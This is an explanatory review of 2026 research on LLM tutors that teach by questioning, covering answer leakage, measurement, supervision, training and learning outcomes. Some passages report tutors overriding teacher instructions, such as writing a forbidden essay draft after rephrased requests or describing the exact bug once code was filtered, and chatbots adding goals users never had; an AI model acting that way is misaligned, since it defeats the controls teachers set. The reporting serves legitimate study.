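The evidence on hidden goals is more discouraging. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a bank customer who tells a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to use a credit card at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the customer's checking account and overdraws it. Asking how and when to pay would have prevented the mistake.

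Their November 2026 study tested this with five kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. A simulated user had several goals but told the model only some of them. The model also received the plan the user expected it to follow, which contained clues to the other goals. An answer was fully correct only if it named every goal and no others.

In the first experiment, no model asked a question without being told to, but the prompts called for the goals immediately, which limits what this result shows. In the second, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions, and another model that knew the goals replied. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers under the first of two prompt wordings.

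| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with replies | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average | 18.0 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 23.8 |

Asking raised Gemma's average by 6.2 points and lowered Qwen's by 5.4. Almost all of Gemma's gain came from Blocksworld, where the second wording of the prompt produced a larger rise, from 11 to 47 percent. Gemma finished fewer puzzles in the second experiment, 385 compared with 417, so its two averages cover slightly different sets of puzzles.

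The replies seem to have led the models to add goals that the user did not have. Gemma did this in 17 percent of its answers before asking and 33 percent afterwards. For Qwen, the share rose from 11 to 36 percent. In the bank example, this would be like a chatbot learning about the credit card and then also changing the customer's payment date for every other bill.

The simulated user is a weakness of the experiment. It often listed all the goals outright, which made the task much easier than finding them through questions. At other times it made the task harder by giving false information or repeating the question. A real customer might know the answer but express it badly, or might not have thought about the payment date until the chatbot asked.

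## Will a model told to teach by questions keep doing so?

Models told to teach by questions often give away answers they were told to withhold (answer leakage), and some keep questioning a student who needs an explanation. Supervision and further training have reduced leakage, but only in small tests with simulated students. In real use, many students also ignore the tutor's questions.

### What a Socratic tutor prompt contains

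Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, published a full Socratic tutor prompt from their research on how well chatbots fit explanations to what a user already knows. Its main parts are:

- **Role.** The model is an "expert Q&A assistant" that helps the user understand a topic accurately.
- **Good questions.** A question should call for reasoning, such as predicting a consequence or explaining why something matters. The tutor may not ask for facts that the user could look up, such as a list of risk factors.
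- **Length.** Each reply contains one question, or a one-sentence hint and a question, with no numbered lists.
- **Withholding.** The tutor never gives the full answer, even if the user asks for a complete explanation.
- **Help for a stuck user.** After repeated failed attempts, the tutor may briefly clarify one point.

In the shirt problem, the tutor could ask a pupil what 20 percent off $96 would leave, because the pupil has to work out a consequence, but it could not ask the pupil to recite the discount formula.

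The prompt has no rule for when the tutor should stop withholding the answer. It allows a stuck user at most a brief clarification, and it has no instructions for what to do once the user has solved the problem. The paper's summary of the strategy mentions an exception for users who want confirmation, but the prompt has none. One rule limits replies to two short sentences, while the next allows three. Incomplete or contradictory prompts may therefore cause some of the apparent disobedience by tutors.

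Lee and colleagues compared this prompt with two others. Under the "comprehensive" prompt, the model explains everything in its first reply. Under the "adaptive" prompt, it judges the user's level at every turn and explains one idea to a beginner before asking anything. This is a sensible limit on Socratic questioning, since questions cannot draw out knowledge a beginner does not have.

### What models do without such a prompt

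*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,637 replies that GPT-4o mini gave to 203 students in a university course on AI. The system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. Another run of GPT-4o mini sorted the replies by how much of the work they did for the student.

| Level of help | What the reply does | Share of replies |
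|---|---|---|
| Solving | Gives a complete solution, ready to use | 55.2% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or the place of a mistake | 0.3% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try something | 2.0% |
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |

The true share of full solutions is probably higher. Among 300 replies that two of the researchers also labeled by hand, the model mislabeled 57 full solutions as explanations and only 9 explanations as full solutions.

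Students most often asked the model to write something else after it gave a full solution, and most often asked about a concept after it gave an explanation. The solutions may not have caused the requests for more, because students who mainly want working code are likely both to get a full solution and to ask for another.

Nobody had told the model to withhold anything, so these replies broke no instruction. But they show how much a Socratic prompt has to change a model's usual behavior.

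### How a lesson goes wrong

Suppose the pupil works out that 20 percent off $96 leaves $76.80, sees that this is not $80, and does not know what to do next. A tutor with a Socratic prompt can now fail in at least four ways:

- It leaks the answer by explaining that 80 divided by 0.8 is 100.
- It asks, "Shouldn't you divide 80 by 0.8?" The pupil only has to say yes and do the division.
- It asks what the pupil notices, then why the numbers differ, then what else the pupil could try. The pupil answers "I don't know" each time and learns nothing from the exchange.
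- The pupil writes "just tell me", and the tutor gives the answer although the teacher's instructions forbid it.

A better reply would ask what share of the old price the customer paid. If that does not help, the tutor can solve a similar problem, such as a hat that costs $45 after a 10 percent discount. The $45 is 90 percent of the old price, so the old price was $45 divided by 0.9, or $50. The pupil still has to apply the method to the shirt. The example is also a fair response to "just tell me", because it helps the pupil and keeps to the teacher's rule.

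*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor that uses eight levels of help. The last column of the table shows these levels adapted to the shirt.

| Level | Help allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement | "You're making progress." |
| H1 | Restating the problem | "You know the price after the discount and want the price before it." |
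| H2 | Pointing to a concept | "Think about what the 20 percent is a percentage of." |
| H3 | A question about the next step | "What share of the old price did the customer pay?" |
| H4 | The approach in words | "Write the sale price as a share of the old price, then divide by that share." |
| H5 | A worked example of another problem | The $45 hat |
| H6 | A solution with blanks | "80 ÷ __ = __" |
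| H7 | The full solution | "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100" |

"Shouldn't you divide 80 by 0.8?" gives away more than H6 does, even though it looks like H3 because it asks about the next step. A tutor that only makes sure to phrase each reply as a question can therefore still do the pupil's work.

### Measuring whether a tutor keeps to its instructions

The cheapest measure of leakage is a search for forbidden words. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, used one for a tutor that discusses science with Chinese primary-school children. For each question, they listed terms that the child should discover, such as "photosynthesis". During training, they scored each reply as

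R = (listed terms in the reply that the child has not just used) / (all listed terms)

If the list has four terms and the tutor uses two of them, one of which the child has just used, R is 1/4 because the child's term doesn't count. This exemption lets a tutor discuss photosynthesis with a child who asked about it by name. But a word search misses answers given in other words. If the only forbidden term for the shirt is "$100", the search doesn't catch the leading question about dividing by 0.8.

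A second model can judge the meaning of a reply, but it also makes mistakes. In Pisan's first test, the tutor kept to its limit on help in only 54 percent of turns by the judging model's ratings, when the real figure was about 77 percent. The judge had not received the course materials that the tutor was citing, so it rejected correct citations as unsupported, and the calculation counted those rejections as too much help.

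Leakage rates also depend on whether researchers count replies or conversations. If a tutor stays within its limit on 96 percent of replies and its mistakes are independent, it will get through a ten-reply conversation without a mistake only about two times in three. Under the same assumption, a tutor that leaks in 13.3 percent of four-reply conversations makes a mistake in about 3.5 percent of its replies. The two tutors are almost equally reliable per reply, although 96 percent sounds much better than a leak in one of every seven or eight conversations.

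Many tests use simulated students because recruiting real ones is slow and expensive. In the KNOWSIM project, Lee and colleagues built one that keeps a map of the concepts in a topic and which of them depend on others. A concept moves up a level, from "unaware" towards "knows well", when the chatbot explains it and the student already understands what it depends on. The researchers compared the simulation with 705 conversations with real people. Where the results from real people clearly favored one chatbot or teaching strategy over another, the simulation gave the same result 73 percent of the time in mathematics and 74 percent in questions from professional fields, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

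Agreement was perfect for beginners in mathematics (13 matches out of 13) but no better than chance for intermediate students. The simulated students also engaged with 71 to 78 percent of the concepts in a mathematics problem, while real people engaged with 48 to 56 percent. By design, a simulated student cannot forget anything during a session.

Real students' ratings of the tutor were a poor measure of how well it taught. Among 123 people in the mathematics sessions, those who rated the interaction more highly tended to improve slightly less between a test before the conversation and one after it (a correlation of −0.27). A useful measure of teaching should have a clearly positive correlation with improvement.

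### Students who ignore the questions

Benchmarks for tutors also tend to assume that students will answer the tutor's questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, using more than 9,000 conversations from nine datasets. GPT-5 mini scored each turn on two scales. Scaffolding, from 1 to 5, measures how far the tutor guides the student with hints and questions rather than giving the answer. Uptake, from −1 to 1, measures how far the student follows that guidance instead of steering the conversation elsewhere.

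| Dataset | Tutor | Students | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human | Mixed | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human | Real | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Model | Simulated | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | Model told to guide | Real | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | Model told to guide | Real | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | Model told to guide | Real | 2.86 | 0.30 |
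| StudyChat | Model with no such instruction | Real | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | Model with no such instruction | Real | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The first four datasets are benchmarks, and the other five come from chatbots in use. CoMTA, which comes from Khan Academy's chatbot, resembles the benchmarks, probably because its publishers selected examples of effective tutoring. RECIPE4U and StemChat are more typical of real use. In both, the tutors guided less and the students followed less than in any benchmark. In one StemChat conversation, the tutor kept guiding until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

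Simulated students are not the whole explanation, because the real students in QATD2k followed their human tutors closely. Neagu and colleagues suggest that ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences, whereas ignoring a person feels rude. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the QATD2k students were also younger and their tutors started the conversations, while students started the ones with chatbots.

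In the chatbots instructed to guide, more guidance was associated with somewhat more uptake (a correlation of 0.35). Neagu and colleagues warn against treating low uptake as bad. A student who ignores a question may be avoiding work, or may know exactly which fact they need. A benchmark with only cooperative students cannot test whether a tutor handles either case well.

### Chatbots that teachers configure

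*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that university and college educators had set up with their own instructions on Playlab, a nonprofit platform. It analyzed 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, mostly students. A model labeled each conversation using a list of 29 kinds of failure.

The researchers then tried to fix the most common failures with a wrapper, a set of extra instructions placed around the teacher's prompt. Before the lesson, a model lists what the teacher expects the learner to do and supports each item with a quotation. The tutor receives this list at every turn, along with six general rules, such as asking for only one thing at a time. In a test with ten of the chatbots, 100 college students used the originals and another 100 used the wrapped versions. The table shows the percentage of conversations with each failure.

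| Failure | 900 real conversations | Test, original chatbots | Test, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8 | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1 | 39.7 | 7.6 |
| Asked several questions at once, most of which went unanswered | 21.1 | 27.7 | 1.1 |
| Did something the teacher had forbidden | 16.6 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
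| Gave the answer too early | 8.6 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Kept asking guiding questions when the student needed information | 5.7 | 17.5 | 0.8 |

Models ignored the teacher's plan over five times as often as they got facts wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never write a student's essay but writes a full draft after the student rephrases the request twice.

Early answers occurred in 8.6 percent of conversations overall, but one chatbot accounts for roughly 61 of the 77 cases. It gave early answers in about 54 percent of its 113 conversations, compared with about 2 percent for all the other chatbots together. Two other chatbots account for about 41 of the 51 cases of excessive questioning. A teacher therefore learns little from the averages about how a particular chatbot will behave. The 8.6 percent also doesn't measure how often Socratic tutors give answers too early,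 because only 8 of the 35 chatbots were mainly for guiding learning, and an early answer counted as a failure only if the teacher's prompt called for guidance.

The labels for rare failures are also uncertain. The labeling model agreed well with people overall, but the check used only 45 conversations, and at the rates in the table, about four of them would have contained an early answer.

The wrapper reduced the average number of targeted failures per conversation from 1.41 to 0.49. Early answers, which it did not target, rose from 6.0 to 9.8 percent. With 100 conversations in each group, that rise could easily be chance, but the wrapper's wording is a likely cause. One of its rules is to "Give the needed answer or useful next step first." Liu and colleagues think instructions against too many questions push a tutor towards answering sooner. The students in this test were playing a role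 from a short description, so they had less reason than real students to press for answers.

### Supervising and training the tutor

Pisan's tutor combines its prompt with other controls on how much help it gives. Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest level of help allowed, using records of what the student has mastered. The program never reads the student's message, so a claim such as "my TA said it is fine" cannot raise the limit. The tutor then writes a reply, another program removes any solution code, and a second model checks risky replies against the limit. If a reply goes too far, the tutor can revise it once.

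Pisan tested the system with scripted students, some of whom honestly needed help while others tried to extract the answer. Each round of testing revealed a less obvious kind of leak. At first the tutor gave fragments of code with blanks in them. Once the program blocked those, the tutor described the exact bug in words, for example that the student had written "less than or equal" where the program needed "less than". The supervisor also intervened too often. In the first round, it sent back 43 percent of the replies to honest students for revision, partly because the limit was too low for anyone with a real bug to get useful help.

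After several rounds of fixes, the tutor stayed within its limit on every turn, and the supervisor no longer revised any replies to honest students. But each round had only about two dozen turns. A tutor that broke its limit on 12 percent of turns would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 24 turns without breaking it. Pisan also used the same scripted students to find the faults and to confirm the fixes, so new students might expose other faults.

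Training changes the model itself instead of checking its replies. SocraticLM, from 2024, was fine-tuned for Socratic teaching. Google trained LearnLM, from the same year, to follow whatever teaching instructions it receives. A teacher can therefore change LearnLM's method by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing a method built in by training requires more training. Pisan reports that expert raters preferred LearnLM to strong general models.

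Wang and colleagues compared prompting and training directly. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 797 dialogues, about half of them reconstructed from children's conversations on a science website and half synthetic. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight possible replies and training favors those that score above the group's average. The score for a reply was

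0.4 × C + 0.4 × E − γ × R

C measures how much more demanding the thinking in the tutor's reply is than in the child's question. E measures signs of engagement, such as analogies and open questions. R is the leakage score, and its weight γ was either 0.2 or 0.

The researchers tested each tutor on 30 new questions, in conversations of up to four rounds with a simulated child. A conversation succeeded if the child stated the main idea and the tutor used none of the forbidden terms. The table converts the published rates into numbers of conversations.

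| Tutor | Succeeded | Leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with a Socratic prompt | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| After training on dialogues | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning, with the leakage penalty | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| After reinforcement learning, without the penalty | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen-plus, a larger model, with a Socratic prompt and banned terms | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The best trained model leaked in 4 of 30 conversations, or 13.3 percent. The larger model with banned terms leaked in only 2, but in 16 others it withheld the terms and the child never reached the idea. Scoring tutors on leakage alone can therefore favor one that is unhelpful.

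The rise from 9 successes to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 9 leaks to 4 could be, and so could the difference between the versions with and without the leakage penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints, but 30 questions are too few to be sure the penalty did any harm.

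They also conclude that a bigger model is not enough to stop answers being given away, because a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked them in 29 of the 30 conversations. But that model had no Socratic prompt, so the result shows only that a large model gives answers when it has no instruction to withhold them.

The trained tutor does not always ask good questions. When asked why the sky is blue, it replied with three questions: whether the child had noticed that the sky looks different at sunset, what color it is then, and why that might change. Liu and colleagues might count that reply as a failure if the child answered only one of them.

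### Does the student want to be questioned?

In *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), 44 undergraduates solved web-programming problems with a chatbot running on GPT-5.4 mini. They could ask for any kind of help, including hints, examples and explanations, but none asked the chatbot to teach by questions. Fewer than a quarter of their messages specified both the topic and the kind of help they wanted.

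The chatbot often gave more than students requested. Jin and colleagues generated new replies to 209 of the specific questions. Of these replies, 73.3 percent included the requested kind of help, but only 31.0 percent gave that kind and no other. A student who asks for a hint and also gets the solution loses the chance to use the hint. When the researchers added the topic and kind of help to the system prompt for each question, the share of replies that included the requested kind rose to 85.8 percent, and the share that gave only that kind rose to 60.7 percent. These figures are approximate because the model that classified the replies was sometimes wrong.

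HelpCoach is an add-on that questions students before they get help. If a student's message is vague, it offers a template for choosing a topic and a kind of help. In a second study, 40 students all received some training in how to ask for help, and half also used HelpCoach. By the second task, 65.4 percent of the HelpCoach users' first drafts were specific, compared with 33.9 percent for the others. On a six-question test a week later, the HelpCoach users who returned scored 1.9 points higher than before the lesson, and the other returning students scored 0.3 points higher. Only 30 students returned, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

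Students who want to be questioned can choose a study mode in the main commercial chatbots. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all Claude users that August. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. All three started as optional modes. OpenAI built its version from system instructions written with teachers and other specialists, and at launch students could switch it off mid-conversation.

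A pupil who is tired of questions about the shirt can therefore switch off the mode and ask again instead of arguing with the tutor. A school can supervise its own tutor more strictly, but Pisan accepts that a determined student can always type the problem into another chatbot. Pisan therefore counts refusing too much help as a failure in its own right, because it gives students a reason to leave.

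## Do people learn more from a model that asks questions?

A few experiments have found that people learn more from a model that asks questions, but the gains are small, and most of the experiments don't separate the effect of the questions from that of extra time and practice. In the most direct test, adults who worked with a Socratic tutor did slightly better immediately afterwards than adults who read explanations, but also spent almost twice as long. In schools, many students hardly use such tutors, even after making a mistake.

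### Performance with the tool and without it

A pupil can copy an answer from a chatbot without learning anything, so a test of learning has to come after the practice and be taken without the chatbot.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed how far the two results can diverge in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in fall 2023, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and a control group with only textbooks and notes. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the control group, using figures from an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

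| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 127% better | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's scores. If the control group had solved 30 of every 100 practice problems, the open chatbot's users would have solved about 44 and the hint group about 68. The hint group more than doubled the control group's practice score but did no better on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would also have ranked the open chatbot above the textbook, even though the chatbot's users learned less.

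Bastani and colleagues think students used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The hint version prevented most of the harm, but it also included guidance from teachers, as Knowledge at Wharton notes, so the experiment can't show that withholding answers was the reason.

### A tutor that steps in after each mistake

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested Socratic tutoring more directly, in an online experiment with 400 American adults. The experiment included only people who got a simple word problem wrong. In the problem, a farmer has 200 feet of fence for a rectangular field beside a river, and the side along the river needs no fence. Participants had to write an equation for the field's dimensions, such as x + 2y = 200.

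Participants then attempted three related problems, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers and a fence built from materials with different prices. After every attempt they received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned at random:

- **Correct answer.** They saw the right equation and nothing else.
- **Generic explanation.** They also saw a diagram and a prewritten explanation, the same for everyone.
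- **Personalized explanation.** After a mistake, Gemini 3.5 Flash added two or three sentences about that particular mistake.
- **Socratic tutoring.** Gemini 3.5 Flash started a chat and, after a mistake, asked questions that led towards the right equation.

The tutor's design avoided some of the faults that cause other tutors to leak answers or ask questions endlessly. The model had the correct equation and explanation from the start, and a separate program checked whether each new equation was right. If the participant had not succeeded after six replies, the tutor gave the answer and explained it.

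One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for a yard with 500 feet of fence and a 10-foot gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y = 500, but then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it. The participant replied with the right equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

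The tutor led participants to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64 percent. This still measures performance with the tool, and a leading question can produce a right answer from someone who has understood little. The better measure is a five-question test that everyone took without help soon after the session. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one was about the fence with a missing side, which the session had not covered, and the last combined several features in one problem. The table shows the average share of points in each group.

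| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Three closely related questions | Missing side | Combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| Generic explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| Personalized explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Socratic tutoring | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

On the closely related questions, the Socratic group scored 9 points higher than the average of the two explanation groups. This difference of 0.24 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The groups did not differ reliably on the other two questions.

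### How firm is the gain?

The gain was only just significant, with a p-value of .048 against the usual limit of .05. If the tutoring had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 5 percent of the time. The data are compatible with a true gain from almost zero to about 0.48 SD. Asher and colleagues also tested three outcomes. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant about 14 percent of the time. The actual figure is somewhat lower because people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others.

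Before collecting data, Asher and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that Socratic tutoring would not improve learning and would take much longer, so they probably weren't looking for a positive result. But their prediction doesn't make the result less likely to be due to chance, and an experiment of this size would detect a true gain of 0.24 SD only about half the time. Researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the number.

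Socratic tutoring beat the personalized explanations by 12 points but the generic explanation by only 6, and that 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller figure is more relevant to a school that already provides good written explanations.

A larger problem is that the Socratic group practised for about six minutes longer than the others. At the generic explanation group's pace, that is enough time for nearly three more problems, which would have doubled the amount of practice. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this and predict that tutoring would still do better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they have not tested that prediction.

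The Socratic group was also the only one that could retry a problem after a mistake. A program with no language model could offer that by rejecting wrong answers until the learner finds the right one. The tutoring also included sub-questions, comments on the particular mistake and an encouraging tone, so any of these features could account for the gain. Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their mistakes did better on the test, even among those who got the same number of problems right at the first attempt. But more able people probably correct more mistakes, so this does not show that correcting them caused the learning.

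Finally, the test followed almost immediately. The adults may have remembered the equations for half an hour and forgotten them by the next day.

Participants' own reports favored the tutor more clearly. Those who used it found the session less frustrating (by 0.39 SD) and more interesting (by 0.38 SD) than the explanation groups did, even though it lasted longer. This could matter in a course that people are free to quit. They also felt better prepared, by 0.52 SD, which is about twice their measured advantage on the closely related questions.

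### The same model for the same time

A fair comparison of questioning with explaining would use the same model, with the same information, and give both groups of learners the same amount of time. No such trial seems to exist yet. Asher and colleagues' experiment used the same model for Socratic tutoring and personalized explanations, but the time differed between the groups.

The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes the most similar experiment with a different outcome. Cao and colleagues had 199 American college students do exercises on a principle for combining words and pictures in lessons. GPT-5 gave half of them the answer and an explanation immediately. It gave the others encouragement, prompts and hints first, then the answer. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher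 on the test afterwards.

The students who first received hints reported more mental effort and more independence, and they submitted their work more often, so too little practice probably does not explain their lower scores. The result may differ from Asher and colleagues' because hints in a fixed order do not respond to what a learner has just written, as questions can. The subject may also matter. A fencing equation divides naturally into parts that a tutor can ask about, such as the perimeter and then the gate, but a general principle may not.

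The missing trial would be simple to set up with the shirt problem. Both groups would get 15 minutes with the same model, which would have the answers. In one group, the model would question pupils after each mistake. In the other, it would explain the mistake at once, and pupils would spend the time saved on new problems. A week later, everyone would take a test, without the model, on other discounts. The researchers would need about 270 pupils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.24 SD.

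### Should a tutor question beginners at all?

The educational psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in 2006, in *Why minimal guidance during instruction does not work*, that beginners need direct instruction. Their argument is based on the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. An expert can treat a familiar problem as a single item because long-term memory already holds the pattern, but a beginner has to keep track of every part. In the shirt problem, a pupil must remember the sale price, the size of the discount and the fact that the discount applies to an unknown price, while also searching for a method. The search uses up working memory that the pupil needs for learning the method.

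On this view, a teacher should first explain the method and show worked examples, then reduce the help as pupils gain knowledge. Questions that come too early hinder learning. Asher and colleagues cite the 2006 article when they warn that a tutor who misjudges a pupil may replace "one unanswerable question with a series of them".

Defenders of scaffolded practice, in which a tutor breaks a task into manageable steps and supports the learner through them, accept that working memory is limited but reply that good sub-questions reduce the load. A pupil who is asked "What share of the old price did the customer pay?" can think about one relation and ignore the rest for a moment. Asher and colleagues add that explanations often go "in one ear and out the other" when learners have not yet tried the problem. After a failed attempt, learners know what they are missing and can look for it in the feedback.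 They should then try the problem again, because success after a mistake shows them that they can do it.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued against teaching that leaves students to discover things with little help. A tutor that knows the answer, chooses each sub-question and explains everything after six failed replies provides a lot of help. The two sides still disagree about whether beginners should get that help first as an explanation or as a question.

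Asher and colleagues' results give some support for teaching with questions. All their participants had failed the opening problem, so they were beginners at this task, and neither kind of explanation reliably beat seeing the correct equation. Socratic tutoring also did the most to make the session feel less draining and effortful for people with the lowest scores on the opening problem. But those scores made no reliable difference to how much the tutoring helped people on the test. The explanations were also short texts given after a failed attempt, and nobody first received the full lesson with worked examples that direct instruction recommends.

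In contrast, Cao and colleagues found that early explanations worked better than hints. Asher and colleagues themselves expect questions to help only within a certain range of difficulty. Learners don't need them for easy problems, and those who lack most of the background will find even the sub-questions too hard. A pupil who doesn't understand percentages, for example, needs a lesson on them before any question about the shirt.

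### Khanmigo in Tennessee schools

In the experiments so far, researchers arranged for people to use the tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied what happened when 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, made a tutor available for two school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. These students also had Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software.

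Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 SD a year over the two years. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 0.08 SD in the second. A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. By comparison, human tutoring programs raise scores by about 0.3 SD on average.

Detailed records from the second year show how little the students talked to Khanmigo. Of 563 students, 96 percent sent it at least one message. But the typical student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three. Even when an exercise session included a mistake, that student sent a message only 17 percent of the time. The messages were of five kinds:

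| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that students' bare answers are ambiguous. A student who types only "48" may be making as little effort as possible, or may be doing what a Socratic tutor asked.

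In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its window opened automatically soon after an exercise loaded, but students did not send noticeably more messages. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

The trial cannot isolate the effect of questioning, because the chosen grades got the tutor along with exercises matched to their test scores, a requirement to master skills and more time on one website. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which would have separated the tutor's effect from the rest. Indirect evidence suggests that most of the gain came from the practice. An hour on the site raised scores by about 0.007 SD, within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 that other research found for Khan Academy without the tutor. Among students who mastered the same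 number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. Students chose how much to chat, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from the conversations they had.

### Two readings of 0.14

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, thinks that 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the program's impact. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he calls the 0.14 SD gain over the control group the more important measure. He writes that the researchers found this gain among students using Khan Academy when they "isolated only the students who stayed in the intervention program" for the whole second year.

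Oreopoulos and Low kept all students in the analysis, including those who had left the remedial sessions. They explain that comparing only the students who stayed would have been unfair, because students leave when their scores improve. If Khan Academy works, some of its most successful students will leave, and those who stay will be the ones it helped least.

They obtained 0.14 by rescaling the second-year result. Students in the chosen grades were in the remedial sessions for only about 61 percent of that year, on average. If the program affects students only while they attend, its effect on a student who attends all year should be larger than the overall effect:

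0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

A slightly more exact calculation gives the published figure of 0.142. That figure is too high if students keep some of the benefit after they leave. The calculation adds no new evidence, so 0.142 is no more certain than the 0.084 it comes from.

Khan is right that the control group makes the test demanding, since the control group at 14 of the 18 schools used other mathematics software. He also accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo, and his company has redesigned the site to make the tutor part of practice. But 0.14 SD is an estimate for the whole program, so it doesn't measure the separate effect of a tutor that asks questions.

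### Making students finish what they started

One possible remedy is to give students a reason to use the tutor. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a companion experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built their own practice website, NUMI, and tried it with more than 6,000 students during one class period. They randomly gave half the students an AI tutor that could respond to a mistake by taking them through the solution step by step, with questions along the way. The other half saw a worked solution.

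The researchers separately assigned a random half of all the students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. Under this rule, a student who gets an answer from the tutor still has to solve the next problem. About a week later, everyone took a short test without the tutor on the topic they had practised and another one.

Without the tutor, the mastery rule made students complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three right answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. Here too, the success in practice did not last, and the rule had almost no effect on the test a week later. Three right answers in a row can come from repetition or lucky guesses.

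The tutor slowed students down but helped them recover from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among students with the mastery rule, those with the tutor were about 3 percentage points more likely to answer the later question on the first exercise correctly, a difference Oreopoulos and colleagues call only "marginally statistically significant". They did no better on the matching question about the topic they had not practised. For comparison, practising the first exercise without the tutor or the rule had raised later scores by about 4 points.

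This experiment controls for time better than Asher and colleagues' did, because every student had the same class period. But students with the tutor worked through the first exercise more slowly and had less time for the second, so some of the gain on the first may come from spending longer on it. The tutor also explained steps rather than only asking about them, and the comparison group had no AI. The result supports using an AI tutor with a mastery rule, but it doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

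### What the wider research shows

In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported on the Stanford review for Education Week in November and noted that almost every promising use of AI came with caveats. Walker and colleagues started with a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and 42 of these were about tools for students. The collection ends in June 2026, before Asher and colleagues published their experiment.

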